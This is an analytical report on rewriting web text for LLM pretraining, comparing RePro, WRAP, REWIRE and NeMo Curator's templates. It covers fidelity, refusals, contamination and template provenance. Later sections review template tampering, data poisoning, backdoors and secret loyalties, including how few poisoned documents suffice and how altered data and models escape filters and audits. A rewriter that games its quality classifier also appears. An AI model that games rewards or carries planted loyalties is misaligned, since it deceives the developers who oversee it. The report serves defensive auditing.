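The weights also allow a gain in quality to outweigh a loss of fidelity. Suppose a page has a grade of 3. A careful version that raises the grade to 4 and passes all three faithfulness tests earns 3 for quality and 3 for faithfulness, a total of 6. A version with impressive invented background might reach a grade of 5, keep the structure and fail the other two tests, which would earn 6 + 1 = 7. In practice the quality, BERTScore and structure rewards all rose during training while the length reward stayed high, so the model did not generally sacrifice fidelity for quality. It did when the team removed the faithfulness rewards, as the quality reward climbed quickly and the other three measures dropped sharply.

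### What RePro gained over WRAP, ProX and REWIRE

The team used the trained model to rewrite 72 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. A fastText classifier picked the best 7.2 billion tokens of original pages and the best 7.2 billion of rewrites, and student models trained on both for 28.8 billion tokens in total. The comparison includes ProX, in which a 0.3-billion-parameter model writes small editing programs that delete or normalise parts of a page. ProX edits the original instead of writing new text, so it has little opportunity to add facts, but it can delete too much.

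The scores are averages over 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Rewriter size | 400M student | 1.4B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages, 7.2 billion tokens | – | 18.99 | 28.58 |
| Original pages, 14.4 billion tokens | – | 18.90 | 27.11 |
| Original pages and WRAP | 7B | 19.54 | 28.34 |
| Original pages and ProX | 0.3B | 19.62 | 29.00 |
| Original pages and REWIRE | 70B | 20.13 | 29.03 |
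| Original pages and RePro | 4B | 21.66 | 29.93 |

RePro has the highest average at both student sizes, but its lead over REWIRE shrinks from 1.5 points with the smaller student to 0.9 with the larger one. In a later version of the paper, a 2.8-billion-parameter student showed a relative gain of 3.7 percent over training on the original pages, and 4.7 percent after longer training.

REWIRE's text in the table came from a different set of pages, because its developers had not released their code. *RePro* therefore also ran REWIRE's template on its own pages, with Qwen3-4B as the rewriter. The student trained on that text scored 19.87 at the smaller size, against 21.66 for RePro, so neither the pages nor the starting model accounts for the gap. RePro also needed fewer GPU hours to rewrite the 72 billion tokens. It took 1,728, including 192 for training the rewriter, compared with 2,095 for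 WRAP and 63,360 for REWIRE. A version of RePro based on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 took 727 hours and did about as well.

Prompting alone did not produce the same effect. Untrained Qwen3-4B with RePro's template scored 19.85, and adding descriptions of the rewards to the template raised this only to 19.91. The template already banned claims "not found in the original text". This is some evidence that a written instruction is a weak way to secure fidelity, or at least the kind these rewards measure.

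When the rewriter was trained without the three faithfulness rewards, a student trained on its text scored 19.46, lower than with text from plain prompting. The team concludes that faithfulness is crucial to the method. But the experiment removed the limits on structure and length as well as the BERTScore test, and a rewriter trained on quality alone writes long, uniform texts. The uniformity may have hurt the student more than any factual errors did.

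Students trained on less faithful text did better on some tests. At 1.4 billion parameters, the student trained on REWIRE's text scored 2.5 points higher on reading comprehension and 0.9 higher on world knowledge than the one trained on RePro's. *RePro* attributes the knowledge result to facts that REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter model adds from its own training. A developer who judges rewrites by such tests alone could choose the ones that add the most information missing from the original page.

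### RePro's text beside its source

The RePro team also measured fidelity more directly, by having a language model list the key points of each source page and judge whether the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted them. RePro's rewrites supported 95 percent of the points and omitted up to 92 percent fewer than the rewrites from WRAP and REWIRE. This is the most informative fidelity result for these methods, but the test doesn't check for added claims, so a rewrite that kept every key point and added ten false ones would score 100 percent.

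The paper prints one source page with rewrites from several methods, so in this case a reader can confidently attribute the faults. The page lists five facts about the 1915 Gallipoli campaign. It gives the number of deaths for five groups of soldiers and mentions that the Allies withdrew.

| Rewriter | What changed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | "Deaths" became "casualties" |
| RePro | "Deaths" became "casualties"; added "initial advances"; turned the list into paragraphs |
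| WRAP | Added that the campaign became a symbol of bravery |
| REWIRE | Added the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, several battles and Churchill's resignation |
| RePro without faithfulness rewards | Added war aims and a starting date of 19 May 1915 |
| RePro with fastText as the quality reward | Replaced all the figures with a remark about "substantial loss of life on both sides" |

In military usage, casualties include the wounded, so the first change makes the losses look much smaller than they were. A similarity score tends to miss this kind of error because the numbers are all correct and the new word is close to the old one. The date of 19 May is wrong, because the landings began on 25 April. REWIRE's additions are mostly real history, but the page contained none of them.

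The rewrite in the last row is the most extreme. It describes the page ("The text outlines five significant facts") but omits the figures, and it adds "both sides" although the source listed no Turkish deaths. The team had trained this rewriter to score highly on a classifier of the kind that developers use to select training data, and it learned an academic tone that raised its score.

The table shows that RePro departs from the source here, though clearly less than REWIRE does, so the team's claim that it strictly keeps to the original content and structure is too generous. RePro makes a similar slip in another printed example. The source page has a line about the model Kate Upton representing *Elle* magazine, and in RePro's version she is "renowned" and on the cover.

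### What a rewriter softens, refuses or leaves out

Instruction tuning teaches a model to decline some requests and to write politely, so the model may refuse to rewrite a page about drug doses or soften an angry complaint into "concerns". It may also remove the attacker's slur from a witness's account of an attack, even if the slur is what made the attack a hate crime.

Post-processing determines what happens when the model refuses to rewrite a page. If the program keeps only outputs that begin with a fixed phrase, it will usually discard the refusal, and the page will be missing from the rewritten data. Someone who reads only the output won't notice the omission. Without such a check, a refusal that is long enough can become training text.

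There is little evidence on how often this happens. *RePro*'s key-point count includes all omissions, whether the model avoided a passage or dropped it as unimportant. *RePro* also reports that untrained Qwen3-4B tended to write shorter, summary-like texts, so ordinary compression probably accounts for many omissions. The lost details about Williams could have either cause. Softening is not inevitable, since GPT-4.1 nano produced many paraphrases of insults about animals that passed a strict fidelity test in experiments by Gisler and colleagues. But those researchers discarded the paraphrases that failed, and insults about animals are a mild case.

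RePro's rewrites scored higher than their source pages on all 13 of DataMan's criteria, including one called sensitivity. The higher sensitivity score may mean that the rewriter made some pages milder, or it may equally reflect the removal of advertisements. The paper does not examine which explanation is right.

Rewriting can remove doubt as well as anger. In one of RePro's examples, a forum user answers a programming question with "i THINK" and a line of working, and the rewrite states the same working and answer as fact. The fastText classifier ranked the original above 4.8 percent of pages and the rewrite above 97.9 percent. Better formatting and grammar must explain much of that jump. Still, the filter would have discarded the hesitant version and selected the confident one, so filtering after rewriting can reinforce the rewriter's changes to tone.

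A developer could check which topics are being lost by grouping the source pages by topic and comparing the share of each group that yields an accepted rewrite. If 2 percent of all pages fail but 30 percent of pages on overdoses do, the rewriter or the post-processing is disproportionately removing pages on that topic. Comparing the lengths of source and rewrite within each group would help find passages that the model left out.

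### Overlap with test questions

Fidelity is a disadvantage when the page contains a benchmark question, because a faithful rewrite keeps the question and its answer. The student model's score on that benchmark then partly reflects having trained on them. Niklaus and colleagues searched samples of 5 billion tokens for ten-token overlaps with test items, and the number of overlaps differed more between rewriter models than between templates.

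| Text | Flagged documents per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Source pages (FineWeb-HQ) | 841 |
| Rewrites, average of four templates | 735 |
| Lowest template (Tutorial) | 728 |
| Highest template (Math) | 744 |
| Lowest rewriter (Falcon 3) | 633 |
| Highest rewriter (Llama 3.2) | 858 |
| DCLM | 365 |
| REWIRE | About 1,900 |

They conclude that rephrasing does not amplify contamination. This holds on average, with a contamination rate 13 percent lower in the rewrites than in the source pages, but the rate in Llama 3.2's rewrites was slightly higher. Even in the worst combination, the Tutorial template with Llama 3.2, the search flagged only 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057 percent.

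The search finds only identical wording, so it can miss a question that SmolLM2 has reworded, even when the answer is intact. The decline from 841 to 735 is therefore not evidence that fewer test questions got through. Searching the source pages and removing every rewrite of a flagged page would be a better safeguard, though it would still miss questions already paraphrased on those pages.

### A practical order of checks

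All of these comparisons require a record that links each rewrite to the exact segment of text the model received. A developer can then run the checks that need few resources on every rewrite and the more demanding ones only on samples.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the source pages for test questions | Copied benchmark items | Paraphrased items |
| Apply rules on format and length | Many refusals, comments and broken outputs | Any error in a well-formed text |
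| Look up each number and name from the rewrite in the source | Invented or changed figures and people | Correct figures attached to the wrong thing, such as deaths that become casualties |
| Compare embeddings | Rewrites on a different subject | Negations, single numbers, changes of stance |
| Compare failure rates by subject | Refusals and discarded topics | Softened passages in accepted rewrites |
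| Have a model compare claims in both directions | Additions, omissions and contradictions | Lost doubt or attribution, unless the instructions ask for it; errors that the judge model shares with the rewriter |
| Have people read pages and rewrites side by side | Changes of tone, and faults that nobody thought to look for | Rare faults |

The number check needs adjusting for each template. For instance, a word problem can legitimately contain new numbers, and a program has to recognise "forty-three thousand" as 43,000. For comparing claims, a judge from a different model family than the rephraser is preferable, since a model may overlook errors it tends to make.

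Human reading comes last because people can read only a small share of the rewrites. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen pairs and find no fault, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the rewrites are faulty. One FinePhrase template has roughly 340 million texts, so more than 3 million of them could still be faulty. Random samples also tend to miss rare subjects. If one page in 10,000 is about a particular subject, a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including any such page, so reviewers who care about that subject have to sample it separately.

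## Who can change a template and what record the change leaves

By comparing a rewrite with its source page, a developer can see that the rewriter model dropped an expression of doubt or added a battle the page doesn't mention. To find out whether the model made a mistake or followed an instruction, the developer needs the exact prompt the model received. Whether that prompt still exists depends on where the developer keeps the template and how each run uses it.

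### Where NeMo Curator keeps its templates

NeMo Curator's public repository, for example, contains the pipeline behind Nemotron-CC, according to NVIDIA's *Building Nemotron-CC, A High-Quality Trillion Token Dataset for LLM Pretraining*.

The templates are constants (named pieces of text that the rest of the program refers to) in a single source file, prompts.py. NVIDIA's reference page for that file, *nemo_curator.stages.synthetic.nemotron_cc.prompts*, lists seven constants: the five templates and two system messages. Each template has its own stage, a program component that puts a page into the template's slot, sends the request to the rewriter model and stores the answer.

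A stage uses the text in the file by default, but a user's program can replace it when starting a run. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.synthetic.nemotron_cc.nemotron_cc* lists both the template and the system message as arguments, which are values the program can pass to the stage.

| Setting | Default | What a run can do |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The constant in prompts.py | Replace it |
| System message | A constant in prompts.py | Replace it |
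| Rewriter model | None | Name any model |
| Temperature and top-p | None | Set any values |
| Name of the output column | A fixed word, such as "distill" | Replace it |

The shared file therefore contains only part of the recipe. For instance, Nemotron-CC's temperature of 0.5 appears in NVIDIA's example scripts rather than with the templates.

NVIDIA also explains how to use a completely different template. The user defines a new stage in about a dozen lines of code, writes any instruction into it, and keeps the rest of the pipeline.

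### A change to the file and a setting for one run

Suppose an engineer decides that Distill keeps too much argument, and wants to add the line "Leave out unresolved disputes" (an invented example).

If an engineer edits prompts.py, the version-control program Git stores the old and new wording, the time and a name. A colleague can find the change years later, and a project can require someone else's approval before accepting it. The name is the least reliable part of this record because Git users type their own names into its settings. It is reliable only if the code-hosting service checks who logged in or the engineer signs the change with a cryptographic key.

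She could instead pass the longer template to the stage as an argument for one run. This leaves the shared file unchanged, along with most of what a colleague would check later. The output column is still called "distill", because its name is a separate setting. The stage's name doesn't show the change either, since all five stages default to the name "NemotronCCBaseStage". If the longer template still requires the opening phrase, the outputs also pass the post-processing check for it.

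The remaining evidence is the script that launched the run. If she saved that script in version control, the record is as good as the one for the shared file. If she typed the setting into an interactive session or later overwrote the script, the record may be gone.

Overrides let developers test template wordings without review. Developers try many wordings before they settle on one, as Maini and colleagues did for WRAP, and reviewing every attempt would slow them down. Overrides become a problem when runs that produce real training data can also use them without review.

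### What a run's output and logs contain

The example run in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Pipelines* starts from a table of identifiers, page text and quality scores. It adds a column for the generated text and writes the table to a folder. The run does not save the template, the model's name or the temperature with the result.

The five stages also have no obvious place to save a copy of the request. The functions they share, listed in NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.synthetic.nemotron_cc.base*, build the request, send it and process the response, but none is described as saving a copy. A team can easily add one that does, and NVIDIA may well keep fuller logs in its own production runs than in its public examples.

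Recording which template produced each output takes little storage. A program can compute a hash of the template, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the template changes, and save it with every output. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for FinePhrase's 1.35 billion texts would take about 43 gigabytes, compared with roughly 2 terabytes for the texts themselves at four characters per token. Saving one hash per output file would take far less. The developer also has to keep the template behind each hash, because nobody can reconstruct the template from the hash.

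Only a log of the complete request, saved as the program sends it, reliably records which template was used. In NVIDIA's example, the script passes the template to the preprocessing step, which uses its length to calculate how much room is left for the page. The stage then gets its template separately, by default from prompts.py. If someone changes the template in the script but not in the stage, the text will be written under the old instruction, while a log of the script's settings will contain the new one.

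The name of the rewriter model can be misleading in a similar way. NVIDIA's example script sends its requests to a remote service that the company runs, so the script records a name such as Llama 3.3 70B, but the company decides which weights are used for that name. A second version of the stages, built on a tool called NeMo Data Designer, adds another step because the stage refers to the model by an alias, and a separate configuration assigns a model to that alias.

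That configuration can also come from a file, according to NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.synthetic.nemo_data_designer.data_designer*. By default, the stage suppresses the tool's log output. NVIDIA's example of a suppressed message is a progress notice, so turning the output on might not preserve the prompts. The tool automatically counts tokens, but the count shows only how much text went to the model.

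### Changes outside the template

A run can also alter the training text without changing any template. In NVIDIA's recipe, a filter in the user's script sends pages with a quality score above 11 to the question, Distill, Extract Knowledge and Knowledge List templates, and the rest to the Wikipedia-style template. Changing that threshold changes which templates apply to perhaps millions of pages.

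The quality threshold is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's sample code scores pages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, whose highest score is 5, so without an adjustment every page would fall below the threshold and go to the Wikipedia-style template. NVIDIA notes the mismatch and suggests multiplying the scores by 4 or changing the threshold. Multiplying turns a score of 3 into 12, which counts as high quality here, but Niklaus and colleagues count only scores of 4 and 5 as high quality.

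The threshold also differs from the one used for the original dataset. Su and colleagues applied Distill only to band 19, the top band of their ranking, and left bands 12 to 18 unrewritten. A user who ranks pages as they did and follows the current recipe will apply Distill to bands 12 to 18 as well.

The functions that connect the steps can also be edited unnoticed. NVIDIA supplies them in a tutorial folder, outside the installed library, and recommends copying the file into one's own project. A team's changes to its copy do not appear in NVIDIA's public history.

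### Different texts under the name Distill

A template's name is not enough to identify its wording, even without an override. Public sources contain at least two versions of the Distill template, used or shown with several models.

| Source | System message | Instruction against additions | Required opening | Rewriter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC paper | None printed | Two sentences, the second with a grammatical slip | None printed | Mistral NeMo 12B |
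| NVIDIA's documentation | Describes an assistant that is "brilliant at reasoning" | One sentence | "Paraphrased Text:" | Llama 3.3 70B or Nemotron 3 Super, as examples |
| FinePhrase appendix | None printed | The same two sentences, with the slip | None printed | Gemma 3 1B |

The appendix by Su and colleagues includes the ungrammatical instruction "Do not adding new or unsubstantiated claims", and Niklaus and colleagues reproduce it exactly. They presumably copied it from the paper or its code, because the version in NVIDIA's documentation lacks that sentence.

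The documentation's version also leaves out the warning against "a simplistic summary", the aim of making the text more readable, and the instruction to retain supporting evidence. It keeps the instruction to retain examples and explanations of reasoning. The missing instruction about evidence could matter for a letter complaining about a flood wall, since the flooded street is the writer's evidence.

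NVIDIA may have abridged the template for readers, since the same page refers them to the source code for the full Wikipedia-style prompt. Readers can't check this on the reference page for prompts.py, which prints only the first words of each constant, and those are the same in every version. They have to open the file itself. NVIDIA's link leads to the latest version on the main branch, so anyone who follows it next year may find a different text. A stable reference would include the identifier that Git computes for each saved state of the code.

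The current code reference, like the older one, lists a default system message for all five stages, but the task reference lists one for only two. The sample code for the question template doesn't override this default. If the code reference is right, a user who runs that sample sends the rewriter model a system message, even though the task reference lists none for that template. The discrepancy matters because in the experiment by Gisler and colleagues, a system message alone was enough to pass a preference to the student model.

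The example models differ just as much. Two copies of the task reference name Llama 3.3 70B, and NVIDIA names Nemotron 3 Super in a third, otherwise nearly identical copy. These are only examples, but a developer who copies them and reports using "the Nemotron-CC pipeline" has used a different rewriter from the one used for the published results.

These differences limit what an experiment on Distill can show. Distill's score of 13.17 in the FinePhrase study was measured using the wording in that appendix, with Gemma 3 1B as the rewriter. No published study compares student models trained on text produced with each wording, so the effect of the missing sentences is unknown.

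Mixing versions can also break a run. A developer who combined the paper's template with the documented post-processing would probably lose nearly all of the output, because the template has no instruction to begin with the phrase that the post-processing checks for.

Niklaus and colleagues leave a better record. They publish their templates, code, experimental data and software versions, including vLLM 0.8.4, the program that served the rewriter models. An outsider can therefore repeat a run and look for differences.

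### Cases in which someone changed a prompt or a training run

No developer has publicly confirmed an unauthorised change to a rewriting template, but companies have confirmed unauthorised changes to a chatbot's prompt and to a training project.

In February 2025, users of Grok 3, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system message to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. TechCrunch reported that the instruction appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning when users asked who spread the most misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI reversed the change.

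On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who made the change or whether one person acted alone. It acknowledged that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

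According to Babuschkin, a single employee could change the prompt in the February case without consulting anyone. In May, xAI had a review process, but it did not stop the change. A written rule that prompts need review is therefore weak protection unless the software enforces it.

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It denied that the interference had affected its commercial products or its large language models, and said that rumours of thousands of affected processors and tens of millions of dollars in losses were seriously exaggerated. Reuters reported in November that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million dollars.

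The company has published little about how the interference worked or how it found out, so the case is weak evidence about which controls would help. It shows that a junior employee with ordinary access could disrupt a training project at a large developer. Disrupting training also differs from changing what a model learns. A sabotaged run may crash or produce a bad model, which gives colleagues a reason to investigate, but an altered template can produce fluent text and a model that trains normally.

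### Why a deployed prompt gets noticed sooner

A change to a chatbot's system prompt takes effect with the next reply, where any user can see the result. In May 2025, users posted examples of Grok's odd answers within hours. They could also ask Grok about its system prompt, because a deployed model receives it with every conversation.

Users can notice the effect of a rewriting template only much later. The developer first has to generate the text, which took about six days on 100 GPUs for FinePhrase. The developer then filters and mixes the data, trains and instruction-tunes the model, and tests it, which takes weeks or months for a large model. By then, the text may also have reached other developers who train on the released dataset.

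Asking the finished model about the template would not help either, because its training data normally includes the rewrites but not the template. Users can observe the model's behaviour but have no direct way to trace it to one line in a template file from the previous year.

xAI could end the effect of a bad prompt by restoring the old one, but restoring a template changes only future rewrites. To deal with existing rewrites, the developer has to find the affected text, regenerate it and retrain the model, or else try to correct the behaviour with further training. Without a record of which run used which template, finding the affected text may be impossible.

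Templates also stay in use for a long time. WRAP's one-sentence paraphrase instruction, from January 2024, still appears in the version of NVIDIA's documentation that mentions Nemotron 3 Super, a 2026 model.

### What laboratories publish about review

Large laboratories publish some of their internal controls, usually in general terms. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a rule that more than one person must approve code before it enters the branch used to deploy the company's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights and stricter change management. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes an automatic check, explicitly intended to reduce the risk from insiders, that lets software and configuration run in production only after review.

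The OpenAI and Anthropic documents deal mainly with the theft of model weights. Some defences against theft, such as limits on how much data can leave the network, don't prevent someone from changing a template, because the change doesn't require moving data out. Approval rules are more relevant, especially Google's check, which covers configuration as well as code. But none of these documents includes rules for templates that generate training data, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether using a different prompt in one data run would need a second person's approval.

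In its 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI, SP 800-218A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that developers confirm the integrity of training data before using it. For rewritten text, this could mean confirming that nobody has altered the files since the rewriting run finished, which developers can do by comparing hashes. It could also mean confirming that the run used the approved template, which requires a trustworthy record of the run.

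### What supply-chain standards ask for

Software developers face the same problem when they distribute a program, because users have to trust that it came from the published source code. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a standard maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation, has separate levels for source code and builds, the automated runs that turn code into a finished program. Its central concept is provenance, a record of where and how a build produced a file and which inputs it used.

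SLSA was designed for software, but a rewriting run resembles a software build because it takes templates and web pages as inputs and produces a dataset. The last column applies SLSA's requirements to a rewriting run.

| SLSA level | Requirement for software | Equivalent for rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Keep the code in version control | Keep the templates there too |
| Source 4 | Have two trusted people agree to each change | Have a second person approve each new wording |
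| Build 1 | Provide provenance | Publish or store a record with each dataset |
| Build 2 | Have the build service generate and sign the record | Have the computing platform sign it, not the engineer's script |
| Build 3 | Isolate builds, keep signing keys out of their reach, and list all outside parameters | Record every override, including the prompt |

Two-person review alone would not have caught the invented engineer's second method, because she never submitted a change to the shared file. Build 3 requires the record to include every parameter that a user can set, so her longer template would appear in the dataset's provenance. She could not remove it, because she would have no access to the signing key.

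The signature proves which platform made the record and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the template was good or that anyone read the record. A developer who wants to prevent overrides in production, not just record them, can have the platform accept only templates from an approved version of the shared file. Experiments could still use any wording if their output stayed out of the training mix.

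This would take little work compared with checking the rewrites, since one person can read FinePhrase's four templates in a few minutes. Predicting how a line in a template will affect a model is harder, and a second reader may be no better at it than the first.

The reader and the editor could also be AI agents. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. A two-person rule at such a laboratory has to specify whether an AI agent can count as one of the two.

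## Whether a changed template would be noticed

No published study appears to have altered a rephrasing template, trained a model on the output and recorded whether anyone noticed, so the answer has to be inferred from related experiments and from how each check works. A harmful change here means an instruction that makes the rewriter model favour one side, leave out a subject or add claims on many pages, for a purpose the developer has not approved.

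Draganov, Dur and colleagues came closest to testing whether a changed template would be noticed in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). They altered the instruction to a model that generated fine-tuning data, and models trained on the output picked up a preference even after automated filters had screened the data. The experiment used short answers to requests and did not cover web pages or pretraining.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues altered the web pages instead of the template. They planted text in the pages and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph with an ordinary WRAP-style instruction. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of 300 documents, but answers made of random characters survived in only 1.2 percent of 257. Searching for odd characters is therefore a poor way to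 check rewritten text, because rewriting removes most of them but keeps much of the planted content that is in ordinary prose.

### Reviewing the template text

The five Nemotron-CC templates and their two system messages total fewer than 400 words in NVIDIA's documentation, so one person can read them in a few minutes. A general rewriting template doesn't need to name a company, a politician or a cause, and a reviewer can question a line that names one without knowing anything about machine learning.

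Lines with a plausible purpose are harder to judge. The list of disciplines in Extract Knowledge leaves out medicine and sport, and the documentation doesn't explain why. Nothing suggests bad intent, but a reviewer seeing the list for the first time could not tell whether the omission was deliberate or predict what the student model would lose. A project can help by requiring a written reason for every line, which the reviewer can compare with the wording.

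Approval of the shared file is also no evidence about a run that replaces the template when it starts.

### Format filters

The post-processing filters check only length and layout, so they catch template edits that disrupt either one. If someone accidentally deleted the instruction about a required opening phrase, the filters would reject most outputs, and the team would soon notice an almost empty dataset. Changing an instruction about content can leave length and layout intact, and the filters would then miss the change.

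The share of outputs that the filters discard can be more informative. If a template normally loses 3 percent of its outputs and one run loses 5 percent, the template, the model, the settings or the pages have changed. Recording this share for each template and subject takes almost no computing time. But the share will often change for ordinary reasons, so recording it is useful only if someone investigates the changes.

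### Reading samples

The chance of finding a changed template by reading its output depends on three numbers: the share *p* of texts that the change affects, the chance *r* that a reader recognises an affected text, and the number *n* of texts read. A randomly chosen text leads to a find with probability *pr*. The chance of at least one find is therefore

1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

| Affected share | Chance of a find in 1,000 texts, r = 1 | Chance of a find in 1,000 texts, r = 0.1 | Texts for a 95% chance, r = 1 | Texts for a 95% chance, r = 0.1 |
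|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 | 299 |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 10% | 2,995 | About 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1% | About 30,000 | About 300,000 |

A reader will soon notice a template change that affects a tenth of all texts, even if it is hard to recognise. When a change affects only 0.1 percent of texts, a reader who checks 1,000 texts has a 63 percent chance of noticing it if they recognise every affected text, but only about a 10 percent chance if they recognise one in ten.

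Someone who reads only the rewrites will almost never recognise an omission, so *r* depends heavily on whether the reader also has the source page. The average FinePhrase text has about 360 tokens, or 270 words. If a reader needs two minutes to compare such a text with its source, 3,000 comparisons take 100 hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours.

The formula also overestimates the chance of detection, because it treats each affected text as an independent chance to notice the change. Suppose *r* is 0.1 because one reader in ten knows the subject well enough to recognise the change and the other nine never would. A single reader then has at most a 10 percent chance of finding it, however many texts they read. Ten readers chosen independently have up to a 65 percent chance. In such a case, adding readers with different knowledge helps more than having one reader go through more texts.

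A reader who finds an affected text may still not discover the cause. Rewriter models also add and distort facts when the template is unchanged, so someone who sees only one slanted text will reasonably blame the model. There is reason to suspect the template only if the fault recurs and the approved wording does not produce it.

Draganov and colleagues report that their altered samples looked harmless to them, but they did not formally test human readers. No experiment provides a realistic value for *r*.

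### Corpus statistics

A program can calculate averages over the whole dataset, such as text length, the share of each subject and the frequency of each word. With enough texts, even small shifts become measurable. Suppose a word appears in 2.0 percent of a million texts from one run and in 2.1 percent of a million from another. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.020 × 0.980 / 10⁶ + 0.021 × 0.979 / 10⁶) ≈ 0.0002

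or 0.02 percentage points. The shift of 0.1 points is five times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 10,000 texts per run, the same shift would be only half a standard error.

Changes other than the template are a bigger problem than chance. A newer crawl or a different version of the rewriter model can easily move word counts by more than 0.1 points, so the comparison can show the template's effect only if both runs used the same pages, model and settings. It also has to measure the right feature. Simple word counts may barely change when a template leads the rewriter to present people's opinions in the text's own voice instead of attributing them.

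Identifying individual altered texts is even harder. The filters that Draganov and colleagues tested on whole datasets, one based on word counts and one using a judge model, flagged fewer than 6 percent of the altered samples, even when the judge had a full description of the alteration. Basic versions of the same filters flagged 3.6 and 7.8 percent of unaltered data, so they barely distinguished altered text from unaltered text.

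The team also trained a classifier on labelled samples from five datasets, one unaltered and four altered. It identified the right dataset about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. That is too weak for filtering individual texts, but over 1,000 texts it means about 300 correct answers instead of 200, a difference much too large to be chance. Comparing whole runs may therefore reveal a change, although the experiment did not test this.

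### Scores of small trial models

Developers often train a small model on new data and compare its benchmark scores with earlier ones. This is a weak check on a template, because the small model can score well even when the rewriter model did not follow its instructions. Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores from the rewriter that most often failed to produce the requested math problem.

Variation between random seeds also hides small effects. In the FinePhrase study, with one training run each, two templates had to differ by roughly 0.45 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The best and worst templates were 3.5 points apart. Suppose a change made 10 percent of the best template's texts as unhelpful as the worst template's. If the loss were proportional, the score would fall by 0.35 points, which could still be due to chance. If the change affected 1 percent of the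 texts, the score would fall by 0.035 points, and detecting that would take about 300 training runs with each version. One run of this size takes roughly 100 hours on a single H100 GPU.

Benchmark scores can stay almost the same even when a model's behaviour changes seriously. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained with and without planted documents that taught a harmful behaviour. At each of three model sizes, the averages over five benchmarks were within one point of each other. For the largest model, they were 58.5 percent with the documents and 58.3 percent without.

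A trial model is more useful if the tester has a specific question. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text that favoured one company over another, then measured which of two sentences, identical except for the company named, the model gave a higher probability. When the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, models with up to 1.3 billion parameters gave the favoured company's sentence the higher probability 18 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. A developer could use the same kind of test for parties, products or disputed subjects, but it would miss any subject that nobody thought to include.

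In the same experiment, instruction tuning on clean data reduced the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 19.0 points to 2.6. A tester looking for a general preference should therefore test the trial model before instruction tuning as well as after.

### Tests of the finished model

Testers can question the finished model directly or have another model interview it. In the experiment by Draganov and colleagues, a judge model detected something wrong in every direct-questioning test of models that showed the preference openly, but it also raised a false alarm in 30 percent of the tests on an unaltered model. Direct questioning did much worse when the preference appeared only in certain contexts. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished altered models from unaltered ones in either case.

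*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, is about models that covertly serve a particular actor's interests. It reports that researchers can already train small demonstrations that evade black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. It lists an executive at an AI company among the possible beneficiaries, so requiring a second approver is a weaker safeguard if both approvers report to the person who wants the change.

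Testers do find some behaviour of this kind. The same paper mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

When a test of the finished model finds no problem, the result is hard to interpret, because the test may have missed the unwanted behaviour or later training may have removed it. If the test does find a problem, the developer has already paid for the training run and can't tell from the result alone whether the template caused it.

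### How few altered texts could matter

Small shares of planted text are hard to find by reading samples, but they may still do harm. Earlier researchers measured planted text as a percentage of the training data, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that 0.001 percent was enough for a lasting effect on one simple behaviour.

The success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase, while 100 were not. For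 the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

The finding is limited because Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, did not test whether these survive realistic training after pretraining, and found that further training on clean text weakened one of them. They also point out that ordinary evaluations can miss behaviour that appears only under specific conditions.

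Reading samples is a poor way to find a small number of harmful texts. If 250 of the roughly 340 million texts from one FinePhrase template were harmful, a reader who recognised every harmful text would have to read about 4 million texts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

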